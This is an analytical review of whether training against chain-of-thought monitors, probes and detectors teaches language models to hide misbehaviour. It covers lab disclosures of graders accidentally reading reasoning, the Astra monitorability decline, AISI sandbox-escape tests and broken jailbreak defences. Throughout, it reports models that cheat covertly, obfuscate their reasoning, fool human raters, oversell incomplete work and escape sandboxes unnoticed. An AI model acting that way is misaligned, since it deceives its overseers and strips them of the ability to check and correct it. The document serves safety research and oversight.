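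OpenAI recommended against "strong" optimization pressure on reasoning text, and Zvi comments that too much turned out to be "a remarkably small amount", but an engineer couldn't check a training plan against either description. Zvi also counts indirect pressure, and he thinks developers apply some whenever they use information from a monitor in a way that affects any model. OpenAI had raised a version of this concern. A developer who repairs only the flaws that a monitor finds may be steering the model toward flaws the monitor can't find, though OpenAI had seen no evidence of this. A researcher known as Davidad made the point in a children's story, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that no gradient can enter and Toad says that there is still selection pressure.

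Toad is right, but a literal ban on all such pressure would make a monitor pointless, because developers couldn't act on anything it found. Zvi can't mean that, since he also calls this pressure "precious" and tells readers to use it wisely. Though he phrases the rule as a ban, it works more like a limit on how much pressure to use, and nobody knows what that limit is.

Training against a detector often helps at first, which probably did more than anything else to weaken the warning in practice. Zvi explains that a model that keeps getting caught can either stop cheating or learn to fool the monitor. Fooling the monitor is the better solution but harder to find, so the model stops cheating first. A team that tried the technique briefly and checked the results against an independent measure would find a real improvement. That would be good evidence against the warning, but it wouldn't show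 what happens later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research drew a narrower conclusion from OpenAI's paper, that training against a *static* monitor will likely produce a model that cheats covertly. His version is easier to act on, but it leaves open what happens with a monitor that keeps learning.

Zvi also names some incentives. Training against a monitor makes a model look better now, while much of the harm falls on other people later. Long reasoning is expensive to generate, so developers want to shorten it. Users enjoy reading a model's reasoning, so the company has a motive to make it presentable. A developer can act on all of these incentives while fully believing in Goodhart's law.

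### Whether outputs are any safer to train on

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) thinks the mistake begins with training on outputs. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Some bugs get fixed, but the executive can no longer see the others, so nobody works on them. Wentworth argues that RLHF hides problems from AI developers in the same way. In one real case, a network controlling a hand learned to hold it in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grasped the ball. The network didn't need to be very intelligent to do this, because the observers had a consistent blind spot.

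He considers whether this argument proves too much, since companies create such incentives all the time and people have survived. He answers that large organizations do hide problems at every level, and that with the capabilities humans had in the twentieth century, it was hard to wipe out the species by accident.

A commenter found a more serious weakness. Wentworth separates worlds where trial and error works for AI from worlds where it fails, and he assumes that RLHF can't move anyone from one kind to the other. If worlds instead fall along a continuous range with a threshold for survival, a method that fixes some problems and hides others could still help developers cross the threshold, provided they didn't overuse it. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems whether or not alignment researchers help, so research on RLHF adds nothing. This may be correct, but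 it concerns how researchers should spend their time, not whether training on outputs does more good than harm. He also said that the exchange mattered little to his view, because he thinks trial and error is almost certain to fail for artificial general intelligence.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that current models are honest and helpful in most contexts, and takes this as a sign that training on proxies has been good so far. It also repeats a list of the models' faults by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which includes overselling incomplete work, playing down problems and making failures less obvious. One would expect these faults in a system trained to look good to people, and they fit Wentworth's example of the executive. But Greenblatt could still see them, so the warning signs have not disappeared. His list can't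 refute Wentworth's worst case, though, because it would not include faults that nobody can see.

Wentworth's view is at least consistent, and he doesn't have to explain why one proxy is acceptable and another isn't. But it leaves developers with no way to train a model to behave well. He would rather understand neural networks well enough to write the right goal into them directly. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that the alignment field would turn mainly to decoding the internal language of networks within a year or two, and he has since become more pessimistic about it. Until networks are understood that well, even someone who accepts his whole argument has to choose among imperfect methods.

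### Whether internals are any worse

In February 2026 the dispute moved to activations. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* had set out a plan to use interpretability tools "to shape training by sculpting learning from each individual datapoint", and critics cited the warning against "the most forbidden technique".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, answered them in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He warned against an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard of proof that people apply to one method but not to its rivals. By convention, he wrote, developers may train on behavior, should leave reasoning text alone, and don't bother with internals. He saw "no fundamental reason" to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals, since that depends on facts nobody had yet established. Training on internals might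 even help with things that outputs don't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

Bronson Schoen, commenting on the post, offered a reason for the convention. Internal states produce reasoning text, which produces behavior. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. A developer who trains on the internals has no earlier stage to check, so if the bad behavior disappears, they would naturally suspect that the internals have become obfuscated.

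Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different tools. A more complex probe may work where a simple one has failed, and training may spoil the probe for one concept while leaving the others intact. He also questioned how much there was to lose, because he didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in audits still experimental. A weaker version of Schoen's argument still holds. A developer who trains against one probe should expect it to become unreliable, and has to test the others before relying on them.

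Nanda worried more about probes that a developer keeps refitting, say every 100 training steps, than about frozen ones. He guessed that refitting would make the training more effective, but that it might also teach a model to represent things in ways no probe could read. Experiments in Zurich and Tübingen seven months later support the first guess but count somewhat against the second, because in some tests new probes could still read the models afterwards.

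One commenter pointed out that a reward model is roughly a linear probe on the last layer of a network, which makes the line between outputs and internals harder to draw. Developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison isn't exact, because a reward model processes the text with its own network and has no access to the activations of the model being trained. But the probes in *Features as Rewards* also use a separate network, a frozen copy of the original model. Critics who accept RLHF therefore need some other objection to that design.

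Schoen also complained about the burden of proof. He expects laboratories to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone shows that it causes obfuscation, which he considers backwards. Nanda thought this would be easy to demonstrate and said he would probably get a junior researcher to do it. He added that critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was worth keeping. Even if a laboratory and a critic agree on every known fact about evasion, they can still disagree about the next training run because the laboratory is waiting for proof of harm while the critic wants proof of safety.

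### An exception for brains

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the argument from Yudkowsky and Zvi "100% right" and then defends a version of what they oppose. He starts with compassion, noting that people feel distress when they learn that a faraway friend is suffering, even though they can't see or hear it. Some innate reward in the brain must therefore respond to what they *believe*, which makes it a detector that reads internal states and supplies a training signal.

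Byrnes thinks people often escape the distress by learning to hold their beliefs in a form the detector misses. But he argues that the brain avoids the most direct form of the problem by storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. Prediction errors correct the beliefs, while rewards change only the desires, which in his simplified model give each belief or plan a score. He says "the loop doesn't close" because the detector reads the beliefs, but the reward it produces cannot directly rewrite them.

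He soon had to qualify this. A system might already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Rewards can't create the second plan, but they will make it more common if the system happens to try it. The policy-gradient argument in *The Obfuscation Atlas* leads to a similar position about existing language models.

Language models don't keep beliefs and desires apart. A commenter suggested a training method that would confine these rewards to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that such parameters might not exist. Byrnes says that the straightforward version is "almost definitely a very bad idea" for language models. His exception shows that the warning assumes the training signal can reach whatever the detector reads. People who accept the warning can still disagree about whether that holds for a given design.

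### Which detectors to hold back

By April 2026 some of the debate had shifted from whether to train against detectors to which ones to keep out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on several varied proxies and saving others for evaluation. Its evidence includes an Anthropic experiment in which a model's reasoning helped it sneak flaws into code past either of two monitors, but not past both together. The post also proposes that, instead of just penalizing a detected act, developers describe it, work out a general principle that rules it out, and train the model on that principle.

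The writer calls all this a "weak current guess", and even suggests that with enough variety developers might train against every detector they have. Commenters objected that developers would then be unable to tell whether they had produced good behavior or hidden misbehavior. The writer answered that parents rarely avoid teaching children how to behave just to keep a fair test of their upbringing. But parents can judge the result by seeing their children in many unplanned situations, and a developer who had trained against every detector would have no equivalent test before releasing the model.

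The post also summarizes an argument by Matt MacDermott that uses a numerical example to show why it helps to keep a detector out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, 9 of which pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, 9 of which also pass. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the test is easy to get around, almost all of them pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

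A model that passes still has only an even chance of being aligned, and at these rates the developer would need five or six training runs for each model that passed. The benefit also shrinks if training affects the test indirectly. Suppose the developer trains against a related detector and, as a side effect, half of the misaligned models now pass the held-out test. Then 45 misaligned models pass along with the 9 aligned ones, so a model that passes has only a 17% chance of being aligned.

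Kokotajlo drew his red line with this danger in mind. In a comment under the April post, which he admitted he had not yet read, he wrote that no strong principle separates training on behavior from training on reasoning text, because good behavior in training is only a proxy for good behavior when the stakes are high. He considers it essential to have "SOME held-out test set" and that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". He thinks reasoning text is the best candidate for that set.

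This is milder than Zvi's rule, even though Kokotajlo had been giving the warning for longer. It would let developers train on internals as long as an independent check remained. Kokotajlo had earlier suggested a rule about mixing rewards. If developers reward only good reasoning, the model has little reason to cheat, though he expects it to be less capable. If they reward only results, it cheats but leaves the evidence in its reasoning. The problem arises when they reward both, because the model then earns reward by cheating while writing innocent reasoning, as in OpenAI's experiment.

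The red line is hard to apply because "similar" can mean two things. Two detectors may miss the same misbehavior from the start, which a developer can find out by comparing their errors. Or they may fail together only after training against one of them, which nobody can find out without running the training. In the experiments on AI-written text, training against a simple statistical detector worsened the performance of OpenAI's classifier more than training against the classifier itself did. Someone who followed Kokotajlo's advice carefully could have chosen those two detectors as a safe pair.

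Not training against the reasoning text doesn't guarantee an honest record either. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, warned in 2025 against treating this approach as a "panacea", because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the text.

### Hindsight and selection

After OpenAI's result came out, Zvi and Kokotajlo both said they had expected it. People in that position tend to remember their earlier views as clearer than they were. Yudkowsky's sentence avoids this problem because he published it almost three years earlier. The DeepMind team's post avoids it too, and also usefully records doubts alongside agreement. Altman's recommendation shows that the head of OpenAI knew of Yudkowsky's list. But he may not have noticed this point, which was the 27th of more than 40, and it may have been among the many he disagreed with.

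The posts that people still cite are also a selected sample. Byrnes and the April post quote the same two passages from Yudkowsky and Zvi, and the April post credits Byrnes for the selection in a footnote. People repeat warnings that proved right, but they have little reason to cite an old post that predicted training on interpretability would go well, or a warning about another technique that came to nothing. Researchers who had never heard of the problem are unlikely to have written a post saying so. The posts still cited therefore make the warning look more prominent than it probably was.

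Few writers say what they had read. In another post, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger thanks Olah, Nanda, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback and conversations. So people who later took different sides had at least one common acquaintance working on the subject, though the acknowledgement doesn't show which ideas they exchanged.

Even with these gaps, the dates show that some people in AI safety knew of the problem before the experiments of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the engineers who set up training runs, most of whom don't write forum posts.

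In their exercise, members of the DeepMind team often agreed with a point as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much it mattered, and they wished they had scored the two separately. The same distinction helps explain the later arguments. Nearly everyone in the 2026 debate would agree that optimizing against a detector can spoil it, but they disagree about how much this matters. At one end, Wentworth objects to training on outputs at all, and at the other, Nanda wants experiments before anyone rules out training on internals.

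## Disclosures from frontier labs: knowing the risk and acting on it

The forum debates leave out most of the engineers who set up training runs, but published accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI cover some of their work. Both companies have reported training in which graders could read a model's reasoning text. A grader is a program, usually another language model, that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. If it lowers the score because the reasoning includes an admission, such as a plan to fake a test result, it is acting as a detector, and training teaches the model not to write such admissions. Training doesn't have this effect if the grader ignores the reasoning, so giving a grader access to the reasoning makes evasion possible but doesn't prove that any occurred.

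### Three exposures at Anthropic

In the first case, which involved Claude Opus 4, graders had access to the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training against reasoning text. A pilot risk report on Opus 4 disclosed the problem, and Redwood Research credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for the disclosure.

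By February 2026, Anthropic was treating such an exposure as a mistake. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed some of the model's reasoning to graders. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but most of these came near the end of training, and Redwood Research thinks even so few could plausibly have influenced the model's behavior.

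In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger exposure. A separate technical error had let graders read the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). A commenter on Redwood Research's post quoted an explanation that the problem arose in only three areas: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

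The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the training of Opus 4.6 contained two errors of the same type. Anthropic found the one that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, but the one that affected about one episode in 12 persisted into a later model. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first discovery, at least for this problem.

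Redwood Research also offers what it calls wild speculation about the cause. It suggests that many groups at Anthropic were probably building training environments in parallel, that any group could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. A company can fail in these conditions even if almost everyone is careful. If 50 groups each have an independent 2% chance of making the mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

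Redwood Research estimated that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would catch most faulty environments before anyone trained on them. One method is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 examples look fine is about 1 in 4,000. This check would probably have missed the smaller error, because 100 examples have at most a 1% chance of including it. Another method is to change only the reasoning text in an episode and see whether the grader's score changes by more than its usual random variation.

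This estimate relies on hindsight. Someone reading 100 examples will catch the error only if they know that graders must not see the reasoning, and Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic may not have made this clear. A company also has many other things to audit, each of which seems to take little work on its own. Still, a leading AI company can easily spare a couple of person-weeks, so the effort required is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

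Anthropic's priorities probably mattered more. Its risk report relied little on reasoning text to argue that the models were safe, so protecting that text was not a top priority. For this reason, Redwood Research doesn't consider the incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company takes more care over the measures it relies on most.

It is hard to tell whether the accidental exposures changed the models. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote part of the post, guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into text than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect penalized the reasoning, but he doesn't think the exposures were the main way this happened. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training on the answers can also affect the reasoning. The examples of reasoning that Anthropic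 used to start the training may also have had gaps.

The reader who quoted the three areas suggested comparing how well the models can control their reasoning text on office tasks, where graders saw the reasoning, and on software engineering, where they didn't. If the exposure mattered, the models' control might differ between the two. A difference would be suggestive, but the two types of work differ in other ways, and habits learned on one may carry over to the other.

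### OpenAI's rule and how it failed

In the same post, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. Redwood's evidence was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write that they intended to misbehave, and that people at OpenAI were reportedly working hard to protect the reasoning.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes a company rule against supervising the reasoning process that dates back to its first reasoning models. He explains that much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes down. If developers reward only the results, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in that reasoning. He calls this approach OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

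After Redwood Research published its praise, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken the rule by accident. It had built a system that automatically detects graded reasoning, and when staff scanned past training runs with it, they found that graders had read the reasoning of several GPT-5 series models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer thinks the scan may reliably prevent this particular mistake.

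Redwood Research's praise was therefore mistaken about OpenAI's process, but it may still have been right about the text. It relied on how openly the models reasoned, and small amounts of accidental grading may not have changed that. OpenAI ran three sets of tests to find out:

| Test | Result | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't | They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different instructions | An effect on about 1% of scores |
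| Track a monitorability score through the affected stages of training | It stayed fairly constant, and a repeat of the training for GPT-5.4 Instant didn't affect it either | The loss of a rare type of admission, and any effect that only a repeat of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking would have revealed |
| Put pressure on reasoning text on purpose, in separate experiments | Various amounts of training were not enough to change various features of the text | Features that change more easily than the ones OpenAI studied |

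The monitorability score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, and Redwood Research had no major objections to its method. In all but one of the separate experiments, OpenAI applied the pressure to more samples than had been affected in any released model.

Together the tests make a large, obvious effect unlikely. The reviewer is less sure about small effects, because leading companies do so much reinforcement learning that a small share of it can still be a lot. If the reasoning changed the scores in 1% of the 1.5% of episodes that the grader scored, it changed 0.015% of all scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), so 0.015% would be 1.5 billion tokens. Almost none of the published research on how quickly monitorability declines used that much reinforcement learning. OpenAI knows the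 true amount but treats it as a commercial secret.

The review gives an example of harm that the tests would miss. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 of every million episodes overall (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake), and the grader lowers the score only in those. Over the whole run, the model could learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitorability score, stayed the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely, but they couldn't share their reasons.

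In this example, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model tried to take one. But developers would lose a sign that the model had bad goals. They might also train later models on its outputs and pass the problem on.

In the reviewer's personal judgment, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have raised about releasing these models. The reviewer also tentatively guessed that there was a 3% chance the grading had taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or other worrying things. The reviewer also thought the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favorable evidence, because several of OpenAI's assurances rely on information it didn't share.

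OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its account, revised it in response to the most important criticisms, and added answers to the reviewer's main questions. Navaie's pilot study suggests that this kind of outside review is uncommon.

The review warns company staff and activists against focusing too much on accidents like this one. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on any unreliable reasoning habits. Training on a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, as lukemarks and colleagues found on puzzle tasks. Either effect could plausibly be larger than the effect of the accidental grading, and a scan for graded reasoning wouldn't detect either one.

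### Losing the same check without a detector

The warning that companies might lose the ability to read a model's reasoning was well known by then. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had dozens of authors, including Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK government. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed it. The authors signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

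Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model's reasoning may reveal what it is doing. Some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, which they call the *necessity* to think out loud. On easier tasks, the model may write down the steps anyway, which they call the *propensity* to think out loud. Greenblatt thinks training against reasoning text mostly reduces the propensity. Such a model may leave out its reasoning when it can, but it still has to write something down when a task is hard enough.

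The necessity comes from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token the model writes, so reasoning that needs more steps than there are layers has to continue through text the model has already written. If a new design lets a model take more steps before writing anything, or if the model can do more in the same number of steps, it can solve harder problems without leaving a record. Korbak and colleagues warned about new designs in particular, and noted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved.

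This differs from training against a detector because no detector has to supply a reward or penalty, and the model doesn't have to learn to hide anything. A mathematics student who can do a calculation mentally writes down less working than one who can't, without meaning to mislead the examiner. But a developer who relied on the model's written steps loses that check whether or not the model has learned to hide anything. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the text contains less information about what the model is doing, so a better monitor wouldn't help.

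Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't make a more capable model write down reasoning steps it no longer needs.

#### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. For example, a 100-layer network that runs 50 of its layers twice can take 150 steps in a row before it has to write anything.

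Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the example it set. They worried that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this concern with Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, and that he had co-written the position paper.

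OpenAI attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on LessWrong, the company denied that either direct pressure on the reasoning text or changes in the architecture had caused it. Astra uses only a small amount of looping, which OpenAI believed had done minimal damage.

Pachocki gave a fuller list of reasons a few days after the release. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning process. And they increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of this other output, so it is harder to say where the protected text begins.

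He said the strongest argument for quickly building more capable models despite this was that companies need strong, well-aligned AI to defend computer systems against attacks by other AI. But he didn't think this justified racing at any cost. In his view, no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. It added that the worrying findings about monitors came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade them. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the result as a seesaw in which models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

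*Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behavior came from reading its reasoning. Finding no bad intentions in that reasoning proves less when the reasoning reveals less. Evidence from Astra's actions doesn't have this weakness.

According to the critique, capability explains much of the decline but probably not all of it. The drop was larger than the earlier trend suggested, and apparently nobody had predicted it. Astra's training data may also have included text about how companies monitor reasoning. One measured change was in controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should include or leave out. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

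Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI had welcomed low controllability in an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. According to the critique, OpenAI's research at that time found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas Astra's controllability increased during training.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the company didn't break its own rule, but the decline is more worrying than if an accidental penalty had caused it. A company can stop such a penalty once it knows about it, whereas a decline that comes from intelligence itself is hard to stop without giving up some of the intelligence.

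#### OpenAI's prediction

OpenAI investigated the causes further in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes, and treated both as proxies for monitorability. Pachocki and Korbak were co-authors, though Korbak had left OpenAI by then.

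Models reasoned better without writing out their steps when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring will become harder as companies build more intelligent models.

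This partly supports OpenAI's account of Astra, because lower perplexity is close to what people mean by a more capable base model. It also supports the critics' general point that architecture and the choice of training data can matter. It doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the decline in Astra.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that better base models do more without written reasoning. The post asks every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship is as strong as the post suggests, a company could estimate how much of the check it will lose before it finishes training a model, and decide whether the extra capability is worth it.

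That would be close to what the position paper had asked for. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, but not to preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances. If monitorability declined during training, a company might choose to release an earlier version of the model. If a company adopted a design that made reasoning harder to read, it should record that decision in the system card. They even allowed that supervising the reasoning might be worthwhile if it greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly.

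By this standard, OpenAI did much of what Pachocki had agreed to, because it measured the decline, published it and released the model anyway. Whether the release was wise depends on how much safer Astra's behavior really is. The 2025 paper gives no figure for how much monitorability a company may give up, so people who fully agree with it could still disagree about Astra's release.

#### Measurements from outside the companies

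The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has found a similar trend across several models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI had warned in May that this was likely. The findings come from tests that AISI ran on models before their release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

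According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. To solve a 20-minute problem, they would therefore have had to write some steps that a monitor could read, whereas Astra might write none.

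The 40-minute figure may be too high. AISI had also tested Astra before its release, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the institute then saw some chance that the model had seen the test problems during training. The figure also applies only to mathematics, and dangerous plans may need more or less written reasoning than a competition problem of the same length.

AISI also measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, without being noticed by a monitor that checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all its test episodes, and AISI excluded refusals from the 45% figure. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it succeeded in about 16% of all episodes there.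 AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

The newest model that AISI tested, code-named DERWENT and built by a developer AISI didn't name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. The monitor never read the model's reasoning, so AISI tested a different check from the one that Astra weakened. The test matters because OpenAI and others would rely more on monitoring actions if the reasoning became uninformative.

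### What the companies knew, and which companies are missing

The accidents at OpenAI happened even though the company knew the risk. In March 2025 it published the experiment showing that penalties on reasoning text could teach a model to hide its intent. Korbak, by then an OpenAI employee, listed optimization pressure among the threats to readable reasoning in a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The company also had a rule against such pressure. Graders read the reasoning anyway, because the rule depended on many people setting up many graders correctly, and nobody had a reliable way to check their work until OpenAI built the scan.

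Anthropic is a more mixed case. Several of its researchers had signed the position paper, so the company must have known about the risk when it trained Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. With Opus 4, though, it seems not to have decided what it wanted. Its researchers could know about the danger before the company had a policy, and even after it had one, an engineer who built an office task might not know what the policy required.

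So the rival explanation, that people knew the lesson but didn't act on it, is too simple to account for the accidents. OpenAI acted on the lesson by adopting a rule, but didn't verify that its staff were following it. An automated test of what the graders could see would have made a large difference at both companies, while another paper on evasion, or a better name for it, would probably have made little.

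Choosing to train a more capable model is different, because OpenAI's leaders measured the downside and accepted it as a side effect of the capability they wanted. They gave their reasons in public. Someone who fully understood the detector-evasion lesson might have made the same choice, since the lesson barely applies to a model that no longer needs to write its steps down.

The record is also incomplete. Google DeepMind and Meta employees signed the position paper too, but none of the exposures described here happened at those companies. They may have avoided the mistake, not looked for it, or found it and not published it. Before OpenAI ran its scan, an outsider comparing its disclosures with Anthropic's would have concluded that Anthropic was careless and OpenAI careful, as Redwood Research more or less did. A company that searches thoroughly and reports honestly looks worse than one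 that does neither, which gives companies a reason not to search.

Published cases also favor errors that are easy to find. A scan can show that a grader had access to reasoning text, but not what the model would have written otherwise. The most damaging exposures could have the effects that are hardest to see, because a model that has learned to leave out incriminating thoughts produces reasoning that looks normal.

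A duty to report would reduce the reliance on goodwill. Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice turns the position paper's request into a filing to the EU AI Office. A company can still report only what it has measured, so the filing will be most useful if it includes both the company's findings and how it checked what its graders could read.

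## Comparing cases: which explanation fits which failure

OpenAI and Anthropic both knew that penalizing reasoning text could teach a model to hide things, and graders at both companies read that text anyway. Cases where one obstacle was missing help show which obstacles matter. For example, if separate vocabularies kept the lesson from spreading, researchers who shared a vocabulary should have had less trouble with it.

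### Failures among people who knew the standard

A researcher who adjusts a defense against adversarial examples until a robustness test finds no weakness may only have hidden the weakness from that test. The standard remedy is to test the defense with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break that particular defense.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They re-tested 13 defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and still got past every one. Twelve of the 13 teams behind the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

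The testers had expected one defense to survive because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right", but one version's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. The testers weren't trying to reduce every defense's accuracy to zero, and they allow that some of the ideas may still improve robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical", because the tools for a proper test already existed. Many defense designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, but didn't adjust it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers like theirs partly contributed to this, since such papers usually present the attack that worked and leave out how the testers found it and what they tried first.

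For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. So once other people copy an adaptive attack without changing it, it becomes another fixed test that a bad defense can pass. Many researchers used adaptive attacks this way even though they had learned not to trust fixed tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar re-test of 12 language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its developer forbids, and a prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model will read, such as an email. The paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

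The diagnosis was more critical of the defenses' inventors than the one in 2020. Most had tested their defenses with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose automated attack that used little computing power and was not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues write that the earlier lessons "seem to have been overlooked", and that testing was in this respect worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade before.

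Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defenses, three of which came from training a model on known attacks. Of the four approaches they examined, this is the closest to training against a detector. The developers of one of the three, Meta SecAlign, reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it. They note that among image classifiers, only training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes had given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

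Separation from the older research, whether by vocabulary or by community, does not explain what went wrong with Meta SecAlign and StruQ, two of the 12. David Wagner co-wrote both, as well as the 2017 paper that broke ten detectors and the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both StruQ and the paper that broke it.

### Why the test became harder

Eight months earlier, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) had offered a reason why people who knew the standard might still fall short of it. The position paper compares language models with image classifiers. For image classifiers, researchers had agreed on what counted as a successful attack and on how much an attacker could change each pixel, typically 8 steps out of 255. They could also use gradients to find strong attacks automatically.

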